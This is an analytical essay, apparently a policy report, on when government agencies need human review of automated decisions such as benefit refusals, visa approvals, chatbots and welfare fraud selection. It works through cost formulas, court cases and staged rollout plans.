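With half the reviewers, the agency can read about 16,500 files a year at 20 minutes each. It should drop second decisions first, since they correct the fewest errors for the time they take. That still leaves 13,500 claims without a reviewer, and the benefits statute does not allow the system to refuse claims on its own.

The agency could keep the full 20 minutes and let those claims wait. Each year, officials would correct about 990 wrong refusals, but the queue would grow by more than five months' work. It would include about 1,350 people entitled to the benefit, for whom a long wait can do as much harm as a refusal.

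Alternatively, officials could spend less time on most files. If they still spent 20 minutes on each of the 3,000 high-stakes cases, they would have ten minutes for each of the other 27,000. They would then correct as many errors as under the first option if they caught just 30% of the errors in the shorter reviews:

180 + (2,700 × 0.30) = 990.

Shorter reviews are probably the better choice if most files depend on one or two payslips, because ten minutes may be enough to check them. They would be a poor choice for files with medical evidence, which the agency should send to the longer queue. The agency can test the shorter reviews with planted errors for a month before adopting them. It must also check how many correct refusals officials overturn when they have less time.

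If the agency cut the audits, it could use their 2,000 hours for 4,800 more full reviews, which would correct about 290 more wrong refusals. But it would lose its best check on whether ten-minute reviews work on real claims, at the time when it most needed to know. It could instead halve the audit sample and accept a wider margin of error. Switching off the system would make the shortage worse, because the remaining officials would have to decide all 100,000 claims.

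## The argument for little human review in low-risk services

The plan for benefit claims takes 14 full-time posts, which would be absurd for an assistant that answers questions about office hours. Many public services fall somewhere between the two. Canada's directive lets software decide alone at Levels I and II, and the EDPS accepts lighter oversight for lower-risk uses. The argument for little or no prior review in such services goes roughly like this:

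1. Errors are small, and the agency can reverse them.
2. Review costs money and makes people wait.
3. Reviewers correct only some errors and add a few of their own.
4. Other safeguards, such as appeals and monitoring, remain in place.
5. Prior review therefore does more harm than good.

### Objections to each premise

Whether an error is small and reversible depends on what the person needed the decision for. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the official impact assessment of Canada's visitor visa system with applicants' posts on Reddit. The assessment put the system at Level II and rated its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". One person on Reddit, whose parents had already been refused visas, wanted them there for the birth of a child in November. If the department refused them again and reversed that decision in January, they would already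 have missed the birth.

The posts are not a representative sample, only about 5% of them fell into groups specific to visitor visas, and we can't tell from them whether the software caused any refusal or delay. But they are a good reason not to assume that a harm can be reversed just because the decision can. An agency can check by asking a few dozen people who received wrong results what happened next. The premise is sound if the worst consequence was something minor, such as a wasted bus fare.

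Reviewing every result in advance can cost more than correcting errors on appeal, although one objection is that preventing an error may be cheaper than correcting it. At $45 an hour, a 20-minute review costs $15 and a two-hour appeal costs $90, but the agency pays for review in every case and for an appeal only when somebody appeals. If 5% of results are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of those, the agency spends about $500 on 33 reviews to catch one error. Review can also delay an answer until it is useless, for example when someone asks whether an office is open today and an official approves the answer tomorrow.

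Green relies on evidence that reviewers miss errors, but that evidence comes mostly from harder tasks than these. An official comparing an answer with the published office hours would seldom make a mistake. But when a check is that simple, software can usually do it too.

The weakest premise is that other safeguards remain. In the United States, AI uses outside the high-impact class are exempt from all seven minimum practices, including monitoring and appeal, so the classification that justifies dropping prior review can also remove the safeguards meant to replace it. People also rarely appeal over a few dollars. The argument works only if the agency treats keeping the other safeguards as a condition of dropping review. If it says that monitoring makes review unnecessary, it should have to publish what the monitoring finds.

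### When prior review is worth its cost

The argument becomes easier to test when the agency puts numbers on it. Prior review is worthwhile if:

p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·q·M

- p is the chance that the system's result is wrong
- d is the chance that a reviewer corrects a wrong result
- L is the loss that the correction avoids
- c is the cost of the review
- q is the chance that a reviewer spoils a correct result
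- M is the loss from spoiling it.

The left side is the average benefit of reviewing one case, and the right side is the average cost. For the benefits agency's proposed refusals, using invented dollar values:

0.10 × 0.6 × $2,000 = $120

$15 + 0.90 × 0.02 × $2,000 = $51.

Review is clearly worthwhile. The same calculation gives different answers for the agency's approvals and its assistant:

| | Proposed refusals | Approvals | Office-hours assistant |
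|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of error (p) | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.05 |
| Chance of correction (d) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Loss avoided (L) | $2,000 | $2,000 | $5 |
| Cost of review (c) | $15 | $15 | $2 |
| Benefit per case | $120 | $17 | $0.15 |
| Cost per case, including spoiled results | $51 | $54 | At least $2 |

Even a perfect reviewer would save only $0.25 per answer from the assistant, so the case for not reviewing its answers holds however reliable reviewers are. The case for not reviewing approvals depends on officials sometimes spoiling correct ones. If they never did, reviewing an approval would cost $15 and save $17, but if they spoil 2% of correct approvals, review does more harm than good.

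Good appeals also weaken the case for prior review, because L should include only the loss that would remain without that review. If appeals later restored the money to 80% of the people wrongly refused, the average permanent loss would fall to $400, and prior review would be worthwhile only if waiting did at least another $450 of harm on average. Rent arrears could easily cost that much. At the agency, though, appeals alone would reach only 7% of the people wrongly refused, so most of the $2,000 loss would remain.

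An agency that wants to automate a service has an interest in choosing a low value for L. It can measure the error and correction rates with audits, but choosing L requires judgement about people's lives. If the agency publishes its value and the reasons for it, claimants' groups can dispute it.

### The balancing test in Mathews v. Eldridge

US courts weigh similar quantities when someone claims a constitutional right to more procedure. In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, Justice Powell (1976), writing for the US Supreme Court, set out three factors: the private interest at stake, the risk of error together with the probable value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. These correspond roughly to L, to p and d, and to c.

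The government stopped Eldridge's disability benefit after concluding that he could work again. He argued that the Constitution required a hearing with evidence before the benefit stopped. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court had required such a hearing before the government ended welfare payments, because a person wrongly cut off might have nothing to live on while waiting. The Court considered disability benefits different because they did not depend on financial need and the decision relied mainly on medical reports, so a hearing would add less. It therefore ruled against Eldridge, although a final decision after a hearing could take more than a year.

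*Mathews* supports varying procedure with what is at stake, but it gives much less support to removing people from decisions. Before Eldridge's benefit stopped, a physician and a trained assessor had examined the case, a federal examiner had reviewed their conclusion, and Eldridge had received reasons and a chance to reply. An agency that cited *Mathews* to justify replacing these steps with software would be removing the procedures the Court relied on.

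Powell wrote that the risk of error should be judged by "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". Eldridge may have been an exception. Justice Brennan, dissenting, cited indications that the family had lost its home to foreclosure and its furniture to repossession, and that parents and children were sleeping in one bed. An average value of L can be far too low for a few claimants even when it is right for most.

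Mashaw, in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, objects that the test emphasises questions of technique over value. The formula has the same weakness, because it counts wrong results but not whether the person had a say. Its inputs can also change over time. *Adaptable Due Process* argues that the factors may need reweighing for welfare, partly because agencies now end people's benefits through automated decisions that are hard to challenge.

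### Hard cases

Suppose a payment system serves 10 million people and underpays 5% of them by $4, for a total loss of $2 million. Having a person check every payment before it is sent, at $2 each, would cost $20 million and prevent only $1.2 million of the loss if reviewers caught 60% of the errors. An audit would be a much better use of money because the errors probably have a common cause. Experts could examine 400 payments for about $18,000, find around 20 errors and trace the fault. The agency should then repay everyone without waiting for claims, since few people would appeal over $4.

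A small sum can matter greatly to someone poor. Suppose a wrong decision costs most people $40, but one claimant in ten has no savings and loses $400 through late fees and missed work. The average loss is $76. If the software errs in 5% of cases and reviewers catch 60% of those errors, the average benefit of review is $2.28 per case, which is less than the $5 it costs. For claimants without savings, the benefit is $12, so review is worth the cost. The agency should therefore review their cases and leave the others to software. It would have to identify them, perhaps by asking on the form whether the applicant is behind on rent, and some people will not want to say.

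A chatbot's risk can change with the question. Suppose someone asks the office-hours assistant how long they have to appeal, and it answers six months when the limit is three. If one in 20 people who get this wrong answer loses a $2,000 benefit because of it, the average loss is $100. The expected benefit of checking an answer about deadlines rises to $3, more than the $2 cost, even though the service as a whole is still low-risk.

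Having an official read every such answer would still be clumsy. An official can instead approve one paragraph about deadlines for the assistant to repeat word for word. If the assistant still gives someone a wrong deadline, the agency should accept their late appeal. A formal risk grade may not prompt the agency to take either measure. The Government of Canada's scope guide exempts a chatbot that directs clients to government websites, but does not mention one that also tells them about deadlines.

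### Automating approvals and leaving refusals to officials

A popular compromise is to let software approve simple cases and have officials decide the rest. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* describes this approach for visitors who want to extend their stay in Canada. The tool approves eligibility in cases that an officer would very likely approve. An officer then does the security and criminal checks, makes the final decision and can overturn the tool's approval. Officers fully review the other applications and approve most of them.

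Software gives final approval in some cases for electronic travel authorisations and a temporary scheme for Ukrainians, according to IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*. Officers write the rules for both.

This arrangement fits the formula well, since a wrong refusal usually harms the applicant more than a wrong approval does. Even people who don't get an automatic approval can benefit. Suppose a visa office receives 1,000 applications and its officers decide 20 a day, so they need 50 days to finish. If software approves 600, the officers need only 20 days for the other 400. But if the office cuts its staff by more than 60%, those 400 people wait longer than before, while the other 600 get a quick answer.

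Applicants whose files go to an officer may also face suspicion. If 900 of 1,000 applicants qualify, an officer who sees every file should refuse one in ten. If the software first approves 600 of the qualified applicants, the officer should refuse one in four of those left, and may come to expect a problem in each file. Das and colleagues report that, according to the official assessment, officers do not see the triage rules or the system's analysis. But an officer asked to assess an applicant's eligibility can infer that the tool did not approve it.

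There is little direct evidence of such suspicion. An immigration lawyer told New Canadian Media, an online news outlet, that officers are more likely to look for reasons to refuse once a file has a high-risk flag. But the lawyer had seen risk-indicator language in officers' notes only a handful of times in thousands of cases. IRCC guards against this danger in a separate fraud-detection tool, whose results do not go directly to the officers deciding applications, according to its *Question Period Note* (2026).

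Automatic approval can also treat applicants unequally. Some of IRCC's rules come from patterns in past decisions. If earlier officers were too strict with applicants from one country, the tool may classify fewer of those applicants as routine, so more of them will wait longer, even though the tool refuses nobody. According to New Canadian Media, no independent review has yet examined whether the triage system produces uneven results.

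A department could investigate by secretly sending officers some files that the tool would have approved. If officers refused many of them and experts disagreed with those refusals, the officers' suspicion would be a likely cause. The department should also publish approval rates and waiting times by nationality for people the tool did not approve.

The compromise depends on officials really deciding the remaining cases. The International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* discusses court cases about a spreadsheet tool that condenses application files for officers. Officers must still consider the full application, and a decision based on a shortened version may be unreasonable.

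### Aziz Huq's case for a well-calibrated machine decision

The low-risk argument does not rule out a right to a human decision when enough is at stake. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that there is no such general right. He considers whether accuracy, a person's interest in participating and receiving reasons, individual treatment, or wider effects on society could justify one, and concludes that none of them does.

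In reply to the complaint that software judges people by statistics about others, Huq argues that software can use facts about the individual and that officials generalise too. Huq also thinks frequent audits may be a better protection against too much faith in machines than a right to a human decision, because individuals exercise their rights too erratically to be a reliable check. One of Huq's examples is Flint, Michigan. In 2018, after pressure from residents, the city stopped using a highly effective tool for finding defective water pipes, and the people who took over found far fewer of them.

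Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human decision. At a minimum, the software must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry standards of performance. This standard is looser than calibration in statistics, where a system must be right in 90% of the cases in which it is 90% confident. Huq leaves the details of due process, privacy and equality for later work.

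Psyche's *What should you do when a machine’s decision does you wrong* applies similar reasoning to appeals. If mostly wealthy parents challenge their children's school grades, and many of those grades were correct, human reviewers may add more errors than they remove. Suppose 100 parents appeal and 10 of the grades are wrong. If reviewers correct all 10 but wrongly raise 20 of the other 90, the number of errors rises from 10 to 20. The essay concludes that review should examine the tool's overall performance as well as individual cases.

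The opposing arguments are less about accuracy. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that people's flaws do not by themselves justify replacing them with machines, because decisions about people involve special moral and emotional considerations. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes judging a rule learned from data by how far it considers the individual, how uncertain it is and how much harm it could do. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that individuals should be able to challenge AI decisions, and that regulators should also supervise the systems.

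These objections have little force against the office-hours assistant. Learning from software that an office closes at five is no indignity. Huq suggests that welfare claimants might even find software less humiliating to deal with than an official, but gives no measurements. The dignity argument is strongest for accusations. When the state finds that someone committed fraud, even over $30, it is calling them dishonest, so an official should make that decision.

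Accountability does not require an official to read every case either. Someone can answer for the system as a whole by approving its error limit, publishing its results and paying for its mistakes. But a claimant with a misread payslip also needs a person who can correct that one result. Huq describes a woman in Arkansas who lost housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. Nobody found the error until one person looked into it. A well-calibrated system would make fewer such errors but would still need a way to correct them.

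Huq also excluded decisions with an ethical component, arguing that machine learning could not handle them. That was a reasonable view of prediction tools in 2020, but today's language models can weigh a claimant's account of hardship and give reasons for a conclusion, so technical limits alone no longer justify the exclusion. Whether the public wants software to make such judgements is a separate question, though *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) suggests that people may in time prefer government decisions by AI.

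### When an agency cannot afford review

A shortage of staff is a different argument, because it would apply even if errors were disastrous. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT security official at the US Agriculture Department, told a conference in October 2026 that the department no longer had the resources to keep a human in the loop. Rojas was talking about AI tools for IT work, not benefit claims, and wanted them to have minimal privileges and continuous monitoring. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, argued for keeping humans in the loop.

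Staff shortages matter to the formula because officials who spend an hour on one file can't spend it on another. At the benefits agency, reviewing a refusal saves $84 after allowing for spoiled results, or $252 per hour of an official's time. If that official could prevent more harm elsewhere, the agency should move them. Otherwise, dropping the reviews would save $450,000 a year in staff time but lose about $2.5 million in benefits from review, with most of the harm falling on people wrongly refused.

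The shortage argument also undermines the premise that other safeguards remain, because appeals and audits need staff too. An agency without reviewers does have a problem, since requiring review anyway will probably lead to token signatures or a long queue. It can limit the system to approvals, accept slower refusals or ask for more funding. But it should not lower the service's risk grade, because the harm to a claimant doesn't depend on the agency's budget.

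### What a low-risk service can drop

The EDPS's checklist has one set of controls for any system that may affect individuals and another for systems that operators supervise. A service without operators could ignore the whole second set, but that would go too far, because it includes sampling past decisions and the authority to halt the system. The table adapts the benefits agency's plan to its office-hours assistant:

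| Plan item | Drop or keep | Entry for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Prior review | Drop | Answers go out without an official reading them |
| Second officials, caseload limits and planted errors | Drop | There are no reviewers to support or test |
| Provisional payments | Drop | The assistant does not decide claims |
| Risk grade | Keep | One published page with the expected error rate and loss, checked by someone outside the team |
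| Responsible person | Keep | A named official answers for the service |
| Notice | Keep | Each answer says that software wrote it and links to the official page |
| Human help and remedy | Keep | People can phone or visit; the agency accepts a late appeal if a wrong answer caused the delay |
| Records | Keep, for less time | Questions, answers and software versions for one year |
| Monitoring | Keep, on a smaller scale | Staff score 400 random answers twice a year and ask test questions about deadlines every week |
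| Power to stop and fallback | Keep | The named official or a deputy can switch it off; a web page lists the office hours |
| Revision | Keep | Regrade the service before it answers questions about eligibility, or if one error costs someone more than $100 |

The scoring takes about 67 hours a year at five minutes an answer. Adding an hour a week for test questions and 40 hours a year for complaints and corrections brings the reduced plan to about 160 hours a year, a tenth of one full-time post.

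## The argument for little human review in early-stage services

Agencies sometimes defend light review on the ground that a service is new, even where its errors could do serious harm. "Early-stage" can mean very different things:

- a prototype, which developers run on old or invented cases
- shadow mode, in which the system runs on real cases but nobody uses its outputs
- a pilot, in which the system affects real people, though only some of them and only for a time.

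Prior review protects people from wrong results, so a prototype doesn't need it. Nor does a system in shadow mode, because officials still decide every case themselves. People have to check the outputs in both, but only to find out how good the system is. (Old claims contain personal data, so privacy and security rules still apply.)

Shadow mode is harmless only while the outputs stay hidden. If an official at the benefits agency can see that the system would refuse a claim, the agency is already using it for decision support.

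### What the argument assumes about pilots

A pilot does affect people, so the argument needs more premises:

1. The pilot exposes few people.
2. It is short.
3. Participants can leave.
4. Heavy duties would stop the agency learning whether the system works.
5. The agency can therefore run the pilot with little human review.

The first premise implies a limit on the total harm, but not on the harm to each person. Suppose the law let the benefits agency pilot automatic refusals, and the system refused 300 people, 30 of them wrongly. Each of the 30 would lose as much as they would in a national service. Reviewing all 300 refusals would take only 100 hours. The expected-loss test applies to each case separately, so its result doesn't depend on the number of cases. A small scale is a better reason to avoid fixed costs, such as building a database for complaints.

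The effects of a short trial can outlast it. A claimant refused in week two of a six-week pilot is still refused in week seven unless someone reopens the claim. The agency could promise to reopen every refusal at the end, but officials would still have to read the same 300 files, and by then some claimants would have fallen behind on rent. A pilot can also easily run past its planned end, because it continues until someone decides to stop it.

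Consent is a more attractive justification, since people may reasonably accept some risk in return for a quicker answer. But a claimant whose only alternative is a three-month queue has little freedom to decline, and leaving the pilot does not reverse a refused claim. A pilot for detecting fraud cannot let people opt out, since those committing fraud would do so. Relying on consent can also make the results less useful. If mostly confident internet users join, the agency learns little about how the system handles anyone else.

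The premise about learning is partly right. An agency that needed two outside experts and a committee of ministers before trying something on 50 claims might never try it, and shadow mode cannot show whether claimants understand the letters. But much of what the agency learns comes from reviewers, which is a reason to keep them and postpone some of the paperwork instead. If officials read every refusal in the pilot, the agency gets 300 checked results, whereas with no review it has to rely on whatever complaints arrive.

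The main objection to light review is that an agency knows least about a system's error rate when the system is new. Suppose the benefits agency thinks there is a 90% chance that 1% of refusals will be wrong, and a 10% chance that an undiscovered fault will make half of them wrong. The average error rate it should expect is:

0.90 × 1% + 0.10 × 50% = 5.9%.

With the dollar values used earlier for refusals, review costs more than it saves at a rate of 1%, but at 5.9% it saves about $18 more per case than it costs. A team that trusts its system may well plan for 1%, and Canada's practice of giving unknown risks the lowest score would encourage this.

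Staff are also least practised at the start and don't yet know what the system's mistakes look like, so they probably catch fewer of them. This slightly weakens the case for review, but it is mainly a reason to give officials more time for each file. Staff may instead catch more mistakes early on if the agency runs the pilot with keen volunteers, who watch the system more closely than ordinary staff will later. The pilot's catch rate would then be a poor guide to the full service.

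### How the rules treat trials

In the United States, a pilot can be exempt from all seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. OMB sets four conditions in memorandum M-25-21:

- the pilot is limited in scale and duration
- the Chief AI Officer certifies that it may go ahead, and the agency tracks the certification centrally
- when possible, people who may interact with the AI can opt in and out, with enough notice to make an informed decision
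- the agency applies the minimum practices where practicable.

The last condition could restore most of the practices, but the agency decides what is practicable. The memorandum sets no limit on how many people a pilot can include or how long it can run. It requires agencies to publish a summary of every waiver but not of a pilot's certification, so outsiders may find it harder to object to a pilot. The opt-out may also fail to cover claimants who never interact with the AI because an official runs their files through it. Pilots are exempt from the requirement to test before launch, although testing is one of the best ways to make them safer.

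The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive excludes systems in test environments. However, the Government of Canada's scope guide treats a pilot, including a beta test, as production if its outputs contribute to decisions that affect some clients. An official must therefore make the final decision in such a pilot at Level III, just as in a full service. The guide also tells departments to test their safeguards along with the software during development.

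The EU's AI Act mostly exempts research and testing until a system goes on the market or into service, but it does not exempt tests in real-world conditions. Such tests can take place in a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which a regulator supervises development and testing under an agreed plan. Participants who follow the plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith avoid fines under the Act but remain liable for any damage they cause.

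Article 60 lets the developer of an Annex III system test it on real people outside a sandbox, under a plan approved by the regulator. If the regulator doesn't respond within 30 days, the plan normally counts as approved. The test can last six months and be extended once by up to six more. Participants must give informed consent, with an exception for law enforcement, and they can withdraw at any time. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's outputs.

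These conditions support the premises about time and leaving much more strongly than M-25-21 does, but they still don't require anyone to check each output before it takes effect. An agency might be able to reverse a wrong refusal but leave it to the claimant to notice the error.

### What a pilot can prove

Suppose experts check 300 cases from a pilot and find no serious error. If the true rate of serious errors were 1%, the chance of such a clean result would be:

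0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

By the usual 95% standard, the pilot therefore cannot quite rule out a rate of 1%, which would mean 1,000 serious errors in 100,000 claims. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 cases are too few to show it. A handy approximation is to divide three by the number of clean cases:

| Cases checked without a serious error | Highest rate still plausible | Serious errors in 100,000 claims at that rate |
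|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 10,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

Small pilots are good at finding common faults. If one refusal in ten were wrong, checking 30 refusals would turn up at least one error 96% of the time. But a small pilot is likely to miss rare disasters, which may be the main reason for having a reviewer.

Even these limits are too low if the checkers miss serious errors. If they notice only 60% of them, 300 apparently clean cases are compatible with a serious error rate as high as about 1.7%. The cases must also resemble those in the full service, and a pilot in one city office might include hardly any seasonal workers. Finally, the evidence applies to the version that the agency tested, so if the supplier replaces the model in April, clean results from March are weak evidence about the new one.

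### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot as a pilot in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. In March 2024 The Markup, a news outlet that investigates technology, reported that the chatbot was giving illegal advice. It told users that employers could take a share of workers' tips, that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, and that shops could refuse cash. The city strengthened its warnings and kept the chatbot online. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced plans to shut it down.

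The argument's assumptions about pilots fit this chatbot poorly. Anyone with an internet connection could use it, and it ran for more than two years. Business owners could stop using it, but the people most at risk were waiters and tenants, who had never joined the pilot and so could not opt out. It took journalists asking fairly ordinary questions to expose the errors a pilot is meant to reveal.

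The chatbot would have been useless if an official had to approve every answer. But city lawyers could have scored its answers to a few hundred likely questions before the launch, which is close to a shadow mode for chatbots. They would probably have found these errors, since tips and housing vouchers are obvious subjects to test. The city could then have replaced the answers on those subjects with approved text, or delayed the launch.

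Closing one chatbot does not fix how a city manages its AI. The state comptroller found that New York City had only partly implemented recommendations from 2023 on how government should use AI (McDonough, 2026, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*).

### The Universal Credit test

In November 2026 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was running a limited live test of a model that picks out Universal Credit claims for review. Universal Credit is the main benefit for people of working age. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), DWP says that AI only helps to select the cases and that staff make all the decisions.

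DWP calls these checks Targeted Case Reviews. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that a claim selected as possibly incorrect may turn out to be overpaid, underpaid or fraudulent. Staff make the decisions at the end of a review, so if they do their job well, nobody loses money simply because the model selected them. But the people selected still have to go through the review.

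A review can be a serious burden. Jamie Thunder of the anti-poverty charity Z2K told Big Issue that the review team can suspend payments for months, even while the claimant is supplying evidence. The claimant cannot formally challenge a suspension, because it is not a decision to close the claim.

Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a 64-year-old claimant whose first review lasted almost a year and ended with a demand for nearly £2,000. Despite her GP's warning that she was a suicide risk, DWP began another less than three months later, although it is supposed to wait at least six. It has since apologised. There is no indication that AI selected her claim, and one case cannot show how common such harm is. But a model that repeatedly selected the same people could do similar harm even if every final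 decision was correct.

Selecting claims for review may therefore need its own oversight. Canada's scope guide lists launching an investigation into someone's conduct as an example of an administrative decision, so a similar pilot there might well come under the directive. In Britain, an official could read each selected claim before opening a review, and check when DWP last reviewed it and whether the claimant is at risk.

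Parliament has few figures for judging DWP's use of such models. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many referrals officials had upheld, and how the rates varied by protected characteristic, such as age or disability. DWP answered, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use AI or machine learning to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation, and it gave none of the figures. The live test may be consistent with that answer, since a review is not a fraud investigation, but a claim the model selects for review could still lead to one.

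One reason to want the figures is that an earlier DWP model showed disparities between groups. Since 2021 DWP has used machine learning to look for fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments to new claimants. It paid 1.4 million of these in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion, according to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an internal analysis from February 2024 found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality.

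Such disparities do not prove unfairness, because fraud may be more common in some groups. But after nearly five years of use, DWP acknowledged that the model needed retraining and was flagging a disproportionate number of overseas claimants. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* adds that the model's financial return had been minimal.

DWP has a fair reason to test the model on live claims, because often only a review can show whether a claim is wrong. But it may not need the model to select anyone for review. DWP already checks a random sample of claims each year for its official estimate of benefit fraud, which was 2.2% in October. It could run the model on those claims and see whether the ones the model would have selected were wrong more often than the rest.

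Reviews could supply more evidence. In *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) expect the scheme to reach millions of claimants in the coming years.

If the model did well, a live test could be small. Suppose DWP reviewed 400 claims selected by the model and 400 from the random sample, without telling reviewers which were which. If 25% of the model's selections and 15% of the random claims contained errors, the ten-point gap would have a margin of error of about 5.5 points. That would be enough to show that the model found errors more often than random selection did. Comparing results by nationality or disability would take more cases.

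DWP has some experience of working this way. *DWP's approach to innovation*, a National Audit Office report, found that the department pilots and refines new ideas before extending them, but should apply good practice more consistently.

### Starting with full review

The alternative is to review every case at first and reduce review as evidence accumulates. The Cabinet Office's *Test, Learn and Grow Playbook* (2026) tells British teams to write a test plan and use the results to decide whether to continue, pause, scale up or stop. For an automated decision system, the plan should also state what evidence would justify each reduction in review.

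The benefits agency could introduce automatic approvals in the stages below. Officials decide refusals at every stage. A serious error here means a wrong approval that leaves the claimant owing more than $1,000.

| Stage | Role of the system | Human review | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Runs on old claims | Experts decide 2,000 old claims afresh and compare | At most 2% of its approvals are wrong |
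| Shadow mode | Runs on new claims, with outputs hidden | Officials decide every claim; experts settle disagreements and audit 400 agreed approvals | 3,000 proposed approvals with no serious error found |
| Pilot in one office, for six months at most | Proposes approvals | An official checks every approval before it takes effect | Officials catch at least 60% of planted errors, and a practice halt works |
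| Partial review | Approves most claims alone | An official first checks one approval in five, chosen at random | 3,000 checked approvals with no serious error; at most 12 wrong in a separate audit of 400 for seasonal workers |
| Monitoring | Approves claims alone | Experts audit 400 approvals a year | None; the audits continue |

The agency tests its officials in the pilot because it will rely on them in the next stage to find errors in the approvals they check. Someone outside the project team should decide whether each condition has been met, since the team will be keen to move on.

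The agency could collect the evidence quickly. It approves about 280 claims each working day, so shadow mode could cover 3,000 proposed approvals in 11 working days. A scheme with only 200 decisions a year would need 15 years to reach 3,000, so it should keep full review, which would take about 67 hours a year.

Even a good system can fail a condition that allows no serious errors. A system that makes one serious error in every 10,000 approvals has a 26% chance of making at least one in 3,000 approvals. If the system fails the condition, the agency should look for the cause and extend the stage before it considers abandoning the system.

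Moving slowly also makes people wait longer for answers. If automatic approval would be ten days faster, each month of delay adds ten days to the wait for about 5,800 people. This is a good reason to leave a stage as soon as the agency meets the condition for leaving it, but a weaker reason to skip the stage, because a fault the agency missed could affect far more people after a full launch.

### What brings full review back

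The agency should return to full review if:

- a serious error occurs and nobody can explain it by the end of the next working day
- an audit passes its limit
- the law, the claim form or the mix of claimants changes substantially
- the agency wants to use the system for a different decision
- the supplier updates the model and a rerun of old claims gives more changed results than usual.

Existing rules leave room for argument about updates. Under M-25-21, an update is significant only if it meaningfully alters the AI's impact. Under Canada's guide, changes to a system already in use trigger the directive's requirements if, for example, they upgrade its analytical capabilities or change which clients it affects. Security patches and routine maintenance do not trigger them, and retraining does so only if it significantly affects how the system functions.

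These distinctions are sensible, but a team often cannot tell whether retraining matters until it tests the new version. The team should therefore treat every change to the model as significant until the rerun suggests otherwise.

Full review after every model change could take a lot of staff time if updates are frequent. If the supplier changed the model every month and each change required checks on 3,000 approvals, the agency would spend about half its working days in full review. Checking 280 approvals a day would also take about 16 officials, more than the agency's whole team. Keeping the old version in service while the new one runs in shadow mode takes much less staff time, because experts then need to read only the claims on which the two versions disagree and a sample of the rest.

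If the old version is faulty too, the agency has to stop automatic approvals and use the fallback in its plan.
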